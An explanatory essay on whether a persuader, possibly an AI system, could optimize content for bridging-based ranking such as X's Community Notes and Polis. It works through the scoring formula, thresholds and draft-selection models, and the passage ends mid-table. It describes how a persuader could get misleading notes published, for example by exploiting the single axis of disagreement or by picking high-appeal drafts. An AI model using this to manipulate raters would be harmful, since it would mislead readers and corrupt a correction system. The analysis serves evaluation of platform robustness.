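# Can a capable persuader optimize content for bridging-based ranking?

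## What bridging-based ranking is and why a persuader might target it

Bridging-based ranking selects online content by favoring items that people who usually disagree with each other approve of. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where it determines which user-written corrections appear under posts. Most large platforms instead order their feeds by engagement-based ranking, which favors content that a model predicts will draw clicks, replies, shares or viewing time. A bridging system gives each item a bridging score, and the platform displays or promotes the items that score high enough. Because a high score brings an audience, a persuader (a person or an AI system that writes to move opinion in a direction it has chosen) has a reason to write content that scores well.

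### One post, two notes

While Joe Biden was president, the official White House account posted that 750,000 manufacturing jobs had been added under his leadership. Volunteer contributors to Community Notes can respond to such a post by proposing a short, sourced note to display beneath it. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) reproduces the note that X published under this one. According to the note, which linked to government data, the figure was correct compared with 2021, but the gain over 2020 was only about 150,000. Much of the growth was therefore recovery from the pandemic.

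Suppose another contributor had proposed a rival note: "More White House spin. Biden created nothing, people just went back to work." This invented note makes roughly the same point without the numbers or the source, in a tone that flatters one side. Suppose also that 100 users, 70 leaning Republican and 30 leaning Democratic, rate both notes, and that the bridging score is based on their ratings. The combative note gets approval from 66 Republicans and 2 Democrats, for a total of 68. The sourced note gets approval from 42 Republicans and 21 Democrats, for a total of 63. Ranking by total approvals puts the combative note first. A bridging system publishes the sourced note because most raters on each side approve of it, while the combative note never gets the Helpful status that a note needs before all users see it.

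Engagement-based ranking would probably favor the combative note too, since supporters would share it and opponents would argue with it. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) gives a simplified picture of such ranking, in which a post rises in a user's feed when similar users like it, regardless of what dissimilar users think.

The platform doesn't need to know anyone's party, because the system infers disagreement from past ratings. Meta (2025) explained its own version to the Oversight Board, which advises it on content policy, using an example with three raters. Alex and Harshita rate five notes about football videos as helpful, and Maria rates all five as not helpful. None of the five appears, even though two of the three raters liked each one, because Alex and Harshita have no history of disagreeing. When all three later approve of a new note, its chance of publication rises.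 The real calculation uses all raters and notes at once to estimate how much of a note's approval isn't explained by the raters' viewpoints.

Peng and Grimmelmann defend the rule by imagining two groups, one inclined to believe a misleading claim and one inclined to doubt it. If only the believers like a reply, it probably just repeats the claim. If only the doubters like it, it may well be accurate, but it won't change the minds of the people the claim misled. If both groups like it, it is probably a real correction that the believers find convincing. The inference from the doubters' approval to accuracy is the weaker one, since it assumes that the doubters know better or check. The inference from the believers' approval to persuasiveness would interest a persuader because, if it holds, a high bridging score marks text that convinces people who were inclined to resist it.

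### What its proponents hoped for

Aviv Ovadya, a technologist who works on the social effects of internet platforms, made the general case for bridging-based ranking in the Belfer Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking* in May 2022. He argued that attention converts into money and power, so the systems that allocate it help determine which politicians, journalists and entertainers succeed, and that engagement-based ranking rewards divisiveness with attention. Ovadya wanted a counterweight that required neither more censorship nor less anonymity. He thought the other popular reforms fell short because a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most, and letting users choose their own ranking system leaves the rewards for division in place.

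Bridging-based ranking was used before it had that name. YourView, an Australian site where people debated policy before the 2013 federal election, gave extra weight to participants whose comments won support from people on the other side of an issue.

Ovadya then developed the idea into a research agenda with Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London. They define the goal of bridging as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides, and say explicitly that this does not mean getting everyone to believe the same things. Approval from people who usually disagree, which they call diverse approval, is only one possible signal of progress. Others include survey answers about how warmly people feel toward the opposing party and automated estimates of how contemptuous a text is. Ovadya and Thorburn mention the belief that diverse approval goes along with accuracy and good faith,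 but treat it as a heuristic that still needs validation.

Bridging-based ranking is meant to change what people write, so it depends on writers responding to the score. In 2022, Ovadya asked readers to imagine that Facebook rewarded content that led to positive interactions across diverse audiences, and to consider which people, posts and pages would then succeed. A persuader who writes for the score and earns approval by being fair and accurate is therefore doing what the designers wanted. The worry is that a persuader could earn the same approval without being fair or accurate. Engagement-based ranking had already produced engagement-bait, sensational material meant to draw reactions, and Ovadya and Thorburn asked what "bridging-bait" would look like. They also listed as an open problem which bridging signals best resist strategic manipulation.

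A year later, Peng and Grimmelmann judged Community Notes fairly robust to strategic behavior. They acknowledged that this robustness might only reflect a limited group of early adopters who shared the program's aims, and that it was unclear how far organized groups could use the system to display biased messages.

### Where platforms use it

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch and is still the most studied deployment of bridging-based ranking. X publishes around 10% of notes, according to Mündges (2026) in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. AI writers, automated systems that draft and submit notes for human raters to judge, already account for a large share of the published notes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* evaluates seven months of data on them.

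Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. It initially built the replacement for Facebook, Instagram and Threads on X's open-source algorithm. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, the feature had fully launched only in the United States as of September 2026, with tests beginning in 16 Latin American countries.

TikTok took inspiration from the same open-source system for Footnotes, a US pilot that adds written context to videos (TikTok, 2025). Nearly 80,000 users had qualified to contribute by the end of July 2025 (Presser, 2025, *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US*). YouTube started its own pilot in June 2024, using a "bridging-based algorithm" to choose notes (YouTube, *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos*). The notes are rated by the third-party evaluators who give feedback on YouTube's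 search results, rather than by volunteers.

Outside social media, the open-source tool Polis applies a related idea to public consultations, including several on digital policy in Taiwan. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Polis sorts participants into two to five clusters by their voting patterns and gives prominence to the statements with the most agreement across clusters. Participants can then propose variations that might attract broader support, so writing for cross-group approval is part of the process.

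Ranking ordinary posts in feeds is the most ambitious and least developed application. Ovadya and Thorburn cite internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen released. The documents describe experiments that used positive reactions from diverse users to identify good conversations.

### Why the score is worth chasing

An obvious attraction for a persuader is the number of people a note can reach. Meta reported that more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026 alone, and according to Mündges the program produced little more than 50,000 notes in its first year and a half. A published note also appears on reshares of the post, and Meta notifies some of the people who reposted or commented before the note appeared. A persuader with no followers could therefore reach the audience of someone who has millions, including people who would never choose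 to follow the persuader.

A persuader might also want the credibility of a published note. Readers know, or can find out, that people of differing views found the note helpful, but they do not see who wrote it. Meta withholds authors' names so that contributors judge the content and not the person. This is a sensible protection against partisan voting, but it also keeps readers from recognizing an interested party, whose claims they would normally discount. In X's own surveys, which Peng and Grimmelmann cite, people who saw a note were 20 to 40% less likely to believe the post's substance than people who did not. The surveys covered notes in general, so they are evidence that notes can influence readers, but they did not test what a writer with an agenda could do with that influence.

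Few fact-checked posts carry notes, which limits what a persuader could gain by getting notes approved. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told Mantzarlis that she worries the most polarizing claims go without notes. If she is right, a persuader will find approval hardest to get on the subjects where it would most like to change people's minds. But where few posts carry notes, a persuader that can reliably get them published has a good deal of influence over which posts readers see corrected.

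A measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, short calls at a call center might be a sign that staff are solving problems quickly. If the manager starts paying bonuses for short calls, some staff may learn to cut callers off. The average call then gets shorter, but the manager can no longer infer much from its length about whether callers got help.

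Ovadya and Thorburn raise the same possibility for bridging, using the example of puppy videos. Promoting them would win plenty of approval across political lines but might do nothing for political discourse. Puppy videos are harmless, and Goodhart's law describes a tendency, so the damage depends on what raises the score besides the quality the designers care about. Even a cynical writer would have to be accurate, cite good sources and keep a fair tone if raters on both sides rewarded nothing else. But if raters also reward text that merely sounds neutral, or claims that both sides wrongly believe, the writer can use those to raise the score.

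### Two routes to a high score

A persuader can write text that real raters approve of, or it can corrupt the pool of raters, for instance by running many accounts with rating histories that make them appear to hold opposing viewpoints. Most of the safeguards that platforms have published protect the pool. Meta requires contributors to have an account at least six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, admits them from a waitlist gradually and at random, and does not count their ratings until they have submitted ten. Meta also argues that the bridging rule itself offers protection, since a crowd of like-minded users who all vote "helpful" will not get a note published. YouTube uses outside evaluators, which makes the pool even harder to infiltrate.

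These measures do little against someone who writes well. A persuader with one legitimate account, or one approved AI writer, can submit notes to honest raters without breaking any rule against coordination or fake accounts. The writing route is therefore the more revealing test of bridging, because it tests whether honest raters' sincere approval can still mislead. The routes can also overlap, for example when a persuader influences what honest raters believe before they rate.

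Writing for approval amounts to manipulation only if several conditions hold. The persuader has to predict a draft's score better than chance before submitting it, which is easier on X because X publishes its algorithm and rating data. It also has to use those predictions to write text that scores well with human raters, who may behave differently from its model of them. An AI system with only these two abilities would be a productive contributor.

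The harder requirement is to find content that wins approval and also serves the persuader's goal. A sample note in YouTube's *Write notes on videos* corrects a presenter who reports seeing a cassowary fly overhead by pointing out that cassowaries are flightless. Notes like that could win approval without changing anyone's politics. A persuader who wanted to hurt the Biden administration would do better with notes like the one on manufacturing jobs, all accurate, acceptable to both sides, and attached to posts from the same party. Approval ratings cannot show whether such notes would shift opinion toward the persuader's goal. Persuading readers that one jobs figure is misleading is far from changing how they vote, and the effects of many small corrections might add up, fade or cancel out.

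The persuader also has to keep this up against a platform that can respond. On Meta's platforms, a published note may disappear during its first two weeks if later ratings are unfavorable, and the person who wrote the post can ask different contributors to review the note. A platform can also change its algorithm, restrict prolific writers, or check notes in a way that doesn't depend on approval.

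## How a bridging score is calculated

Twitter first used a supermajority rule, publishing a note only if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A group that supplied enough of the ratings could therefore get a note published even if everyone else rejected it. *Birdwatch* (2022), by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, describes the replacement they developed at Twitter, which X still runs as the core of Community Notes. It is a form of matrix factorization, which recommender systems use to predict a person's ratings from patterns in everyone's past ratings. A film service would use such predictions to show each subscriber different films, but Community Notes takes one component of the prediction and uses it as the note's score, which is the same for all users.

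### What the model estimates

The model codes a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. For a rater u and a note n, it predicts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Two of these terms, μ and i_u, don't depend on the note. μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this rater is compared with the rest. Together they make up the rater's baseline. The product f_u × f_n accounts for viewpoint, where f_u is the rater's viewpoint position and f_n is the note's position on the same axis. It raises the predicted rating when the two positions have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's intercept, which serves as its bridging score. It measures the approval that leniency and viewpoint don't explain.

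The axis is whichever line of disagreement best explains the past ratings, and which end counts as positive is arbitrary.

The program estimates all of these values together by regularized least squares. It searches for the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty that grows as the values move away from zero. The penalty's weight is 0.15 on μ, i_u and i_n, and 0.03 on f_u and f_n. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X refits the model every hour on about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, which makes roughly 9 million values to estimate. A note's score can therefore change even when the note gets no new ratings, because ratings on other notes change the estimates for the people who rated it.

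### What a note needs for publication

Under the core model, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also meet other minimums, including one for how far helpful ratings outnumber not-helpful ones. A note that meets all the conditions spends a short time in a preview state before the public sees it, and its status can change until two weeks after its creation.

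The 2022 version counted only notes with at least 5 ratings and raters with at least 10, and it ran the calculation twice. The first run gave each note a provisional status. The program then dropped raters whose early ratings had matched those statuses less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poorly rated notes. These filters removed about half of the raters, and the second run set the final scores from the remaining ratings.

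Since November 2025, X has run a "Gaussian scorer" in addition to the core model. It can publish notes with fewer ratings, after the core model has evaluated them. When Laprevotte rebuilt the core model from public data, only 59.2% of the notes that X had published met both the i_n and the f_n condition. The rebuilt model matches X's own results only moderately, so some of the published notes that missed a condition probably did so because of errors in the reconstruction.

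### A worked example

Suppose that every rater sits at either −0.5 or +0.5 and has a baseline of 0.2, and ignore the penalties for now. A partisan note gets a 1 from everyone at +0.5 and a 0 from everyone at −0.5. The model can match both ratings exactly:

0.2 + i_n + 0.5 × f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n − 0.5 × f_n = 0

The solution is i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 1, so the note fails both conditions. The number of raters on each side doesn't appear in the equations, so the result is the same whether the approving side supplies 50 or 90 of the 100 raters. Under the old supermajority rule, 90 would have been enough. By contrast, a note whose ratings average 0.9 on one side and 0.8 on the other has i_n = 0.65 and f_n = 0.1, so it passes.

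When the two sides are equally far from the center, as here, i_n is the midpoint between their average ratings, minus the baseline. The size of f_n is the gap between the averages. Of the two notes about manufacturing jobs from the previous section, each rated by 70 Republicans and 30 Democrats, the combative note gets an i_n of 0.30 with 68 approvals, while the sourced note gets 0.45 with only 63.

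Suppose that 62 of the 70 Republicans call a third note helpful, but only 12 of the 30 Democrats do. Its i_n is 0.44 and its f_n is 0.49, so it narrowly meets both conditions even though most Democrats rejected it. The conditions require a high average across the axis and a limited gap between its ends, which is a weaker requirement than a majority on each side. The formula alone does not stop such a note, though X's further minimums might.

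The limit on f_n matters most when the two sides are at different distances from the center. If the supporters of the purely partisan note sat at +0.2 and its opponents at −0.8, its i_n would be 0.6, well above the threshold. Its f_n would be 1, and only the limit on f_n would keep the note from appearing.

Sometimes one side doesn't rate a note at all. Suppose that many raters at +0.5 give a note a 1 and nobody at −0.5 rates it. Each rating is 0.8 above the baseline, and the model can fit the ratings equally well by attributing that 0.8 to the note, to viewpoint or to a mixture. The penalties therefore determine the split. Because i_n carries five times the penalty of f_n, the mixture with the smallest total penalty has an i_n of about 0.36 and an f_n of about 0.89, and the note fails. With equal penalties, i_n would have been 0.64 and f_n 0.32, and the note would have passed even though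 only one side had rated it. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalties this way because they cared more about keeping poor notes off the platform than about publishing every good one.

### Why the number of ratings matters

The penalty on i_n also pulls a note's score toward zero when it has few ratings. Laprevotte writes the effect as:

i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r̄ is the average amount by which they exceed what leniency and viewpoint predict. The formula in effect starts every note with about nine ratings that contribute nothing. The 8.97 is the penalty weight of 0.15 multiplied by the average number of ratings per note. A note with an r̄ of 0.65 scores about 0.34 after ten ratings, crosses the threshold at the fifteenth, and reaches about 0.50 after thirty. The sourced note about jobs, with an r̄ of 0.45, needs 72 ratings to cross it. That note has 100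 ratings and scores 0.41. The note that most Democrats rejected also scores about 0.41.

Many notes never collect enough ratings to be published. Laprevotte found 529,847 unpublished notes that met every core condition except the threshold on i_n. About a third of them had an r̄ above 0.40, so more ratings of the same kind would eventually have raised i_n past the threshold. But among the notes in this third that were old enough to have a complete record, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day. Laprevotte proposes publishing such notes by comparing their ratings with those of notes that X has already published. Under the present rule, a bridging score partly measures attention, so the same text is more likely to be published under a post that many raters see.

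Meta doesn't require a fixed number of raters either. According to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), the number needed depends on who is rating and on how many people who usually disagree find the note helpful. Meta keeps its current algorithm closed, so outsiders can't calculate a draft's approximate score the way they can on X.

Favorable ratings can also lower a note's score. This happens whenever a new rating exceeds the prediction by less than the note's current i_n. The note with an r̄ of 0.65 has a score of 0.407 just after its fifteenth rating. If two very lenient raters with baselines of 0.7 then call it helpful, and viewpoint plays no part, each rating is only 0.3 above the model's prediction. The score falls to 0.402 and then to 0.399, and the note loses its place.

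A rater's viewpoint can produce the same effect. When a rater whose position matches the note's slant approves of it, the refitted model may attribute more of the note's support to viewpoint, which raises f_n and lowers i_n. Recruiting sympathizers is therefore an inefficient way for a persuader to raise the score, and approval helps most when it comes from people whose past ratings gave little reason to expect it.

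### Multiplying approval across groups

Polis, the public consultation tool, scores a statement by its support in each group of like-minded participants. The software finds these groups on a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). For each group, it estimates the probability that a member would agree with the statement as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2). The statement's score, called "group-informed consensus", is the product of these estimates across all groups.

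The table shows how the three notes about jobs would score as Polis statements, with Republicans and Democrats as the two groups. It compares the resulting products with the Community Notes values, leaving out the penalties. The last column gives the lower of the two approval rates, which is another way to score bridging.

| Note | Republicans approving | Democrats approving | i_n | Size of f_n | Polis product | Lower approval rate |
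|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combative | 66 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Sourced | 42 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Rejected by most Democrats | 62 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

On i_n alone, the sourced note and the note that most Democrats rejected are almost tied. Polis's product separates them more, because multiplying approval rates gives a lower score when the rates are uneven, and it puts the combative note close to zero. This penalty for unevenness is deliberate. According to *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, even one small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring high. The lower approval rate separates the notes most sharply. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses that measure on Polis data and reports that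 it closely tracks the product in practice.

Polis is much less cautious when a statement has few votes. A statement with a single agree vote from each of two groups scores 0.44, which is higher than the sourced note's score with 100 votes. But Polis does more to get new statements judged. The weighting that decides which statement a participant sees next includes a factor that starts at 9 for a statement without votes and falls toward 1 as votes come in. Notes on X are rated only when raters come across them.

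The product also depends on how the software groups participants. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that the votes alone were not enough to reproduce the groups Polis had reported. One reason is that the software starts each round of grouping from the previous round's result, so the same votes arriving in a different order could produce different groups. A statement that scores well with one set of groups might score badly with another, so someone writing for a high score on Polis would have to anticipate the groups as well as the votes.

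### Predicting approval before anyone votes

Community Notes and Polis wait for people to vote. A social media feed can't always do that, since it has to rank new posts before a varied audience has seen them. Ovadya and Thorburn therefore distinguish observed signals of bridging from predicted ones, and illustrate prediction with an imaginary platform called BridgeTok. BridgeTok collects posts along with the comments, reactions and shares that followed, and has people judge how positive each exchange was. It trains a classifier on those judgments to estimate how positive other exchanges are. It then combines the estimates with its existing information about users' outlooks to look for posts likely to lead to positive exchanges between people who differ.

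A note on X gets an audience only after raters have approved of it, so a writer who misjudges them gets no readers. On BridgeTok, a post would get its first audience based on the classifier's prediction, so a persuader would first have to satisfy the classifier. Text that it wrongly scored as bridging would reach people before anyone on the other side had endorsed it. The platform could correct the error by retraining the classifier on people's reactions, but the post would already have had readers.

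### What the score leaves out

The Community Notes model has no term for truth. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the system with traditional fact-checking, which aims to establish what is true from evidence, while Community Notes relies on agreement among people who see things differently. Evidence affects the score only through the raters, so a false note that both sides believe can get as high an i_n as an accurate one.

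The score also doesn't measure a note's importance. A note pointing out that cassowaries can't fly and a note correcting a claim about a vaccine would get the same score if both received the same ratings.

The score also doesn't measure how a note affects its readers. Twitter studied this in survey experiments, and Wojcik and colleagues used the results to choose among several candidate algorithms. But those results were for whole sets of notes rather than individual ones.

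After accounting for ideology, the model also gives equal influence to all raters who pass its filters, whether they are careful or careless, as Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. A rater who opens and checks the cited source counts no more than one who likes the note's tone.

The core model has only one axis of disagreement, which may be the omission most useful to a persuader. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second axis, but it only reduced the prediction error on ratings they had held back from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept a single axis, which was easier to interpret, and expected to add more as the program grew. The core model still had only one in 2026. In the United States, that axis seems to capture a good deal of party disagreement. In a survey, Democrats found the notes chosen by matrix factorization about 3 percentage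 points more helpful than those chosen by simpler rules, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

Some disagreements have little to do with party. A note about protecting wolves might divide rural from urban users, with both groups spread evenly across the party axis. If 90 of its 100 raters are rural and call it helpful, and the other 10 are urban and do not, the average rating is 0.9 at both ends of the axis. With the baseline of 0.2 from the earlier example, f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.7, so the note passes easily. When the same 90 to 10 split ran along the party axis, i_n was only 0.3.

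Adding more axes might catch such a note, but someone would still have to decide which divisions matter. Ovadya and Thorburn's list of open problems includes how a system could tell a deep political divide from a harmless one, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing.

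## When approval across groups separates from accuracy

The accuracy of approved notes depends on what people choose to write and what raters notice. Most of the evidence comes from notes and news stories whose writers, as far as anyone knows, weren't optimizing for a bridging score. It shows how well approval indicates accuracy before a persuader starts optimizing for approval.

### How accurate approved content is

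The most favorable figure comes from an expert review of notes about COVID-19 vaccines. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 657 of 45,783 notes from December 2022 to December 2023 dealt with COVID-19 vaccination. Reviewers including an infectious disease doctor and a virologist assessed a random sample of 205, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They judged 97.5% entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate.

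Most of these notes addressed errors that were easy to correct. In *X's Community Notes Are a Model for Public Health Success*, Allen and Ayers, two of the researchers behind the review, attribute the accuracy partly to a narrow focus on clear factual errors, such as the claim that vaccines contain 5G chips. An accurate reply to that claim takes little expertise to write or judge. The figure also doesn't measure how much the raters contributed to accuracy, since people may write mostly accurate notes to begin with.

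Experiments with small crowds test the judges more directly, because the researchers choose what people judge. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 news articles from a set that Facebook's systems had flagged as potentially problematic. Each of 1,128 Americans recruited online rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, and their ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The average rating of eight laypeople, balanced between Democrats and Republicans and told who the publisher was, correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, close to the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. A crowd of 26 rated a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen untrue one 86% of the time, but the figure dropped below 80% for articles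 on which the fact-checkers disagreed.

Crowds did worse on fresh stories from unreliable sources. In *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), researchers describe their study in which about 90 American adults and a panel of fact-checkers judged popular articles within 72 hours of publication. All the articles came from outlets known for producing false stories. Politically balanced crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds made up only of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The researchers note that many articles in the Facebook set were months or years old, so the truth about them was better established.

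The less favorable study is probably the better guide for a persuader, since new claims most need notes. But neither study tested bridging. Participants judged the accuracy of articles assigned to them, while Community Notes raters choose which notes to rate and judge whether they are helpful.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, looked for errors in notes that raters had approved, while developing CrowdNotes+, a system that uses language models to write and evaluate health notes. They sampled 634 English-language notes that raters had found helpful and 634 they had found not helpful. GPT-4.1 checked whether each note's sources were relevant to the post and whether the note represented them faithfully. Of the helpful notes, 68 cited nothing relevant and another 89 misrepresented their evidence, leaving 75% that passed both checks. Only 44% of the unhelpful notes passed, so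 approval did carry information about quality.

One failure was a note on a post that claimed the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. Raters found the note helpful even though it cited a page about heart disease risks that didn't mention COVID-19 vaccines.

The 25% failure rate may be an overestimate. GPT-4.1 saw only one passage of a few hundred words from each source and could have missed support elsewhere on the page. A note also failed if it misrepresented any one of its sources, so helpful notes had more chances to fail because they cited more sources than unhelpful ones. Human annotators agreed with 99 of 100 of the model's judgments about misrepresentation, but they read the model's reasoning and saw the same passages, so they wouldn't have caught support that the passages left out.

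Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigor. They didn't vary a note's style while holding its facts constant, so another possible explanation is that raters didn't open the links. Either way, the result is compatible with the 97.5% figure, because a note can be right and still cite a page that doesn't support it. If raters seldom check sources, much of the accuracy of published notes must come from writers who, unlike a persuader, were trying to be accurate.

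### Choosing the best of many drafts

A simple model shows what selection for approval does to quality. Suppose that every draft has a score made up of two parts:

score = quality + appeal

Quality is what the platform wants, such as accuracy and relevance, and appeal is everything else that wins approval, such as a reassuring tone. Across drafts, the two are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

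A writer produces 100 drafts, knows the score of each, and submits the one with the highest score. The best of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the score is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41, so the winning draft scores about 3.5 on average. Quality and appeal vary equally, so each contributes half of that, or about 1.8.

If appeal instead has a standard deviation of 2, the winning draft scores about 5.6. Quality now accounts for only a fifth of the variance in scores, so it rises by about 1.1, a fifth of the gain, while appeal rises by about 4.5. Selection still improves quality, but by much less than it raises the score. A well-meaning AI writer that picks among several drafts should therefore do better than one that submits its first attempt. X's own AI writer picks among several drafts, according to *Community-Driven API and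 AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

A persuader that has already chosen its claim doesn't get this benefit. Suppose the claim is misleading enough to give every draft a quality of −1, and publication requires a score of 2. The persuader then needs a draft with an appeal of at least 3. About one draft in 740 reaches that level if appeal has a standard deviation of 1, compared with about one in 15 if the standard deviation is 2.

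An honest writer whose claim has a quality of +1 needs an appeal of only 1, which takes about 6 drafts when appeal varies little and 3 when it varies a lot. The misleading claim therefore needs over 100 times as many drafts in the first case, but fewer than 5 times as many in the second. An AI system can easily produce 740 drafts, but predicting which one will score well without submitting them all is harder. A persuader that had to try hundreds of drafts on human raters would be easy to notice.

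### What happens when the assumptions fail

The model treats appeal and quality as independent, but they may conflict. For example, a precise figure might make a note more accurate but annoy one side, so the most appealing drafts would tend to leave it out. If appeal has a standard deviation of 2 and its correlation with quality is −0.75, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts has a quality about 0.9 below average. At that standard deviation, selection lowers quality whenever the correlation is below −0.5. A positive correlation, which might arise if careful writers were also better at sounding fair, would have the opposite effect.

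The normal distribution matters too, because it makes extreme appeal very rare. Suppose the standard deviation is again 1, but one draft in 1,000 contains a phrasing that adds 10 to its appeal. With 100 drafts, the phrasing seldom turns up, and the submitted note's quality still rises by about 1.6 on average. With 1,000 drafts, the phrasing turns up more often than not, and a draft that contains it always wins, so the average gain in quality falls to about 1.0. Without the phrasing, 1,000 drafts would have raised quality by about 2.3.

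El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on how often it departs very far from the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reaches a related result about training AI systems on an imperfect reward. If the errors in the reward are independent of the goal, keeping the system close to its starting point is enough for good outcomes when extreme errors are rare enough, but not when they are more common. A platform can learn little from ordinary notes about which case it faces, since a phrasing that appears once in 1,000 drafts might not appear in its data at all.

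Two other assumptions favor the writer: that the drafts are independent and that the writer knows their scores. Drafts from one AI model tend to resemble each other, so 100 of them may offer much less choice than 100 independent ones. The writer also has to estimate the scores, and errors in the estimates reduce what it gains from selection.

These cases correspond to different forms of Goodhart's law in a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes. The ordinary form, called regressional, arises whenever a measure is imperfectly correlated with a goal. A basketball team that chooses players by height alone will get better players than a team that chooses at random, but it won't get the best ones. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 drafts works the same way. A platform can allow for this by assuming that high-scoring content is somewhat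 worse than its score suggests.

In the form they call extremal, optimization reaches extreme cases where the usual relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds, as with the phrasing that adds 10 to appeal. This form is harder to anticipate because past data come mostly from ordinary cases.

In its summary of the classification, *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the adversarial form as someone deliberately gaming the measure. The persuader with the misleading claim fits this form, and average accuracy is a poor guide to what it can do. In the model with both standard deviations at 1, ordinary drafts that score exactly 2 have an average quality of 1, but the persuader's note can have the same score and a quality of −1. If it is one of a thousand published notes, an expert review of 205 of them would probably miss it, and the platform's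 accuracy figure would barely change.

Experiments on optimization don't necessarily cover strategic manipulation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models optimized against a learned measure of quality, but the models were too weak to manipulate the measure strategically. The paper advised caution about extending its results to more capable systems.

### When writers can invest in quality or in tricks

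So far, quality and appeal have varied by chance between drafts, but writers can also work on each deliberately. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations under engagement-based ranking. Creators can put effort into quality, which users like, or into gaming tricks such as sensational wording, which take less effort but which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but users won't consume a post if the tricks outweigh the quality.

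In the model, creators use tricks alongside quality, because quality makes users willing to put up with the tricks. Suppose that users tolerate one unit of tricks for each unit of quality, that a post's score is the sum of the two, and that competition pushes a creator to spend $10 on a post. If quality costs $1 per unit and tricks are free, the creator makes a post with 10 units of each. If tricks cost $0.50 per unit, the creator can afford only about 6.7 units of each. Making tricks more expensive therefore lowers quality, which is one of the paper's more surprising results. Immorlica and colleagues also found the predicted positive correlation between quality and tricks in Twitter data.

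The same might happen with notes if writers pair good evidence with phrasing chosen to please raters. A platform then couldn't identify persuaders by polished phrasing alone, because the best honest writers would use it too.

But the comparison is imperfect. Creators in the model have to provide quality as well because users notice sensational wording and can leave. A rater who doesn't notice that a smooth sentence overstates its source has no reason to object, so the writer has less need to compensate with quality. Creators in the model can also improve their posts in any way their resources allow, whereas a persuader with a false claim can't make the note accurate without giving up the claim.

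### The case that opposed readers are hard to fool

Bridging has a defense that engagement-based ranking lacks. A false claim that helps one side usually hurts the other, so some of the readers whose approval it needs have a motive to look for its flaws. When a persuader flatters its supporters, their opponents tend to become more guarded. For example, Allen and Ayers expect notes about abortion to rest on evidence more than opinion, because both pro-life and pro-choice users are likely to evaluate them.

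Research on raters supports the premise. Mohammadi and colleagues review research showing that contributors were more likely to rate a note unhelpful when its writer was on the opposing side. But contributors with strong political motives also flagged twice as many posts as others, with no noticeable decline in the quality of their flags.

The model can show how much opposition might help. Suppose a note has to score 2 with each side separately, and its appeal to one side is unrelated to its appeal to the other. The table gives the average number of drafts a writer would need.

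| Audience | Standard deviation of appeal | Misleading claim (quality −1) | Accurate claim (quality +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 1 | 740 | 6 |
| One group | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Two opposed groups | 1 | 550,000 | 40 |
| Two opposed groups | 2 | 220 | 11 |

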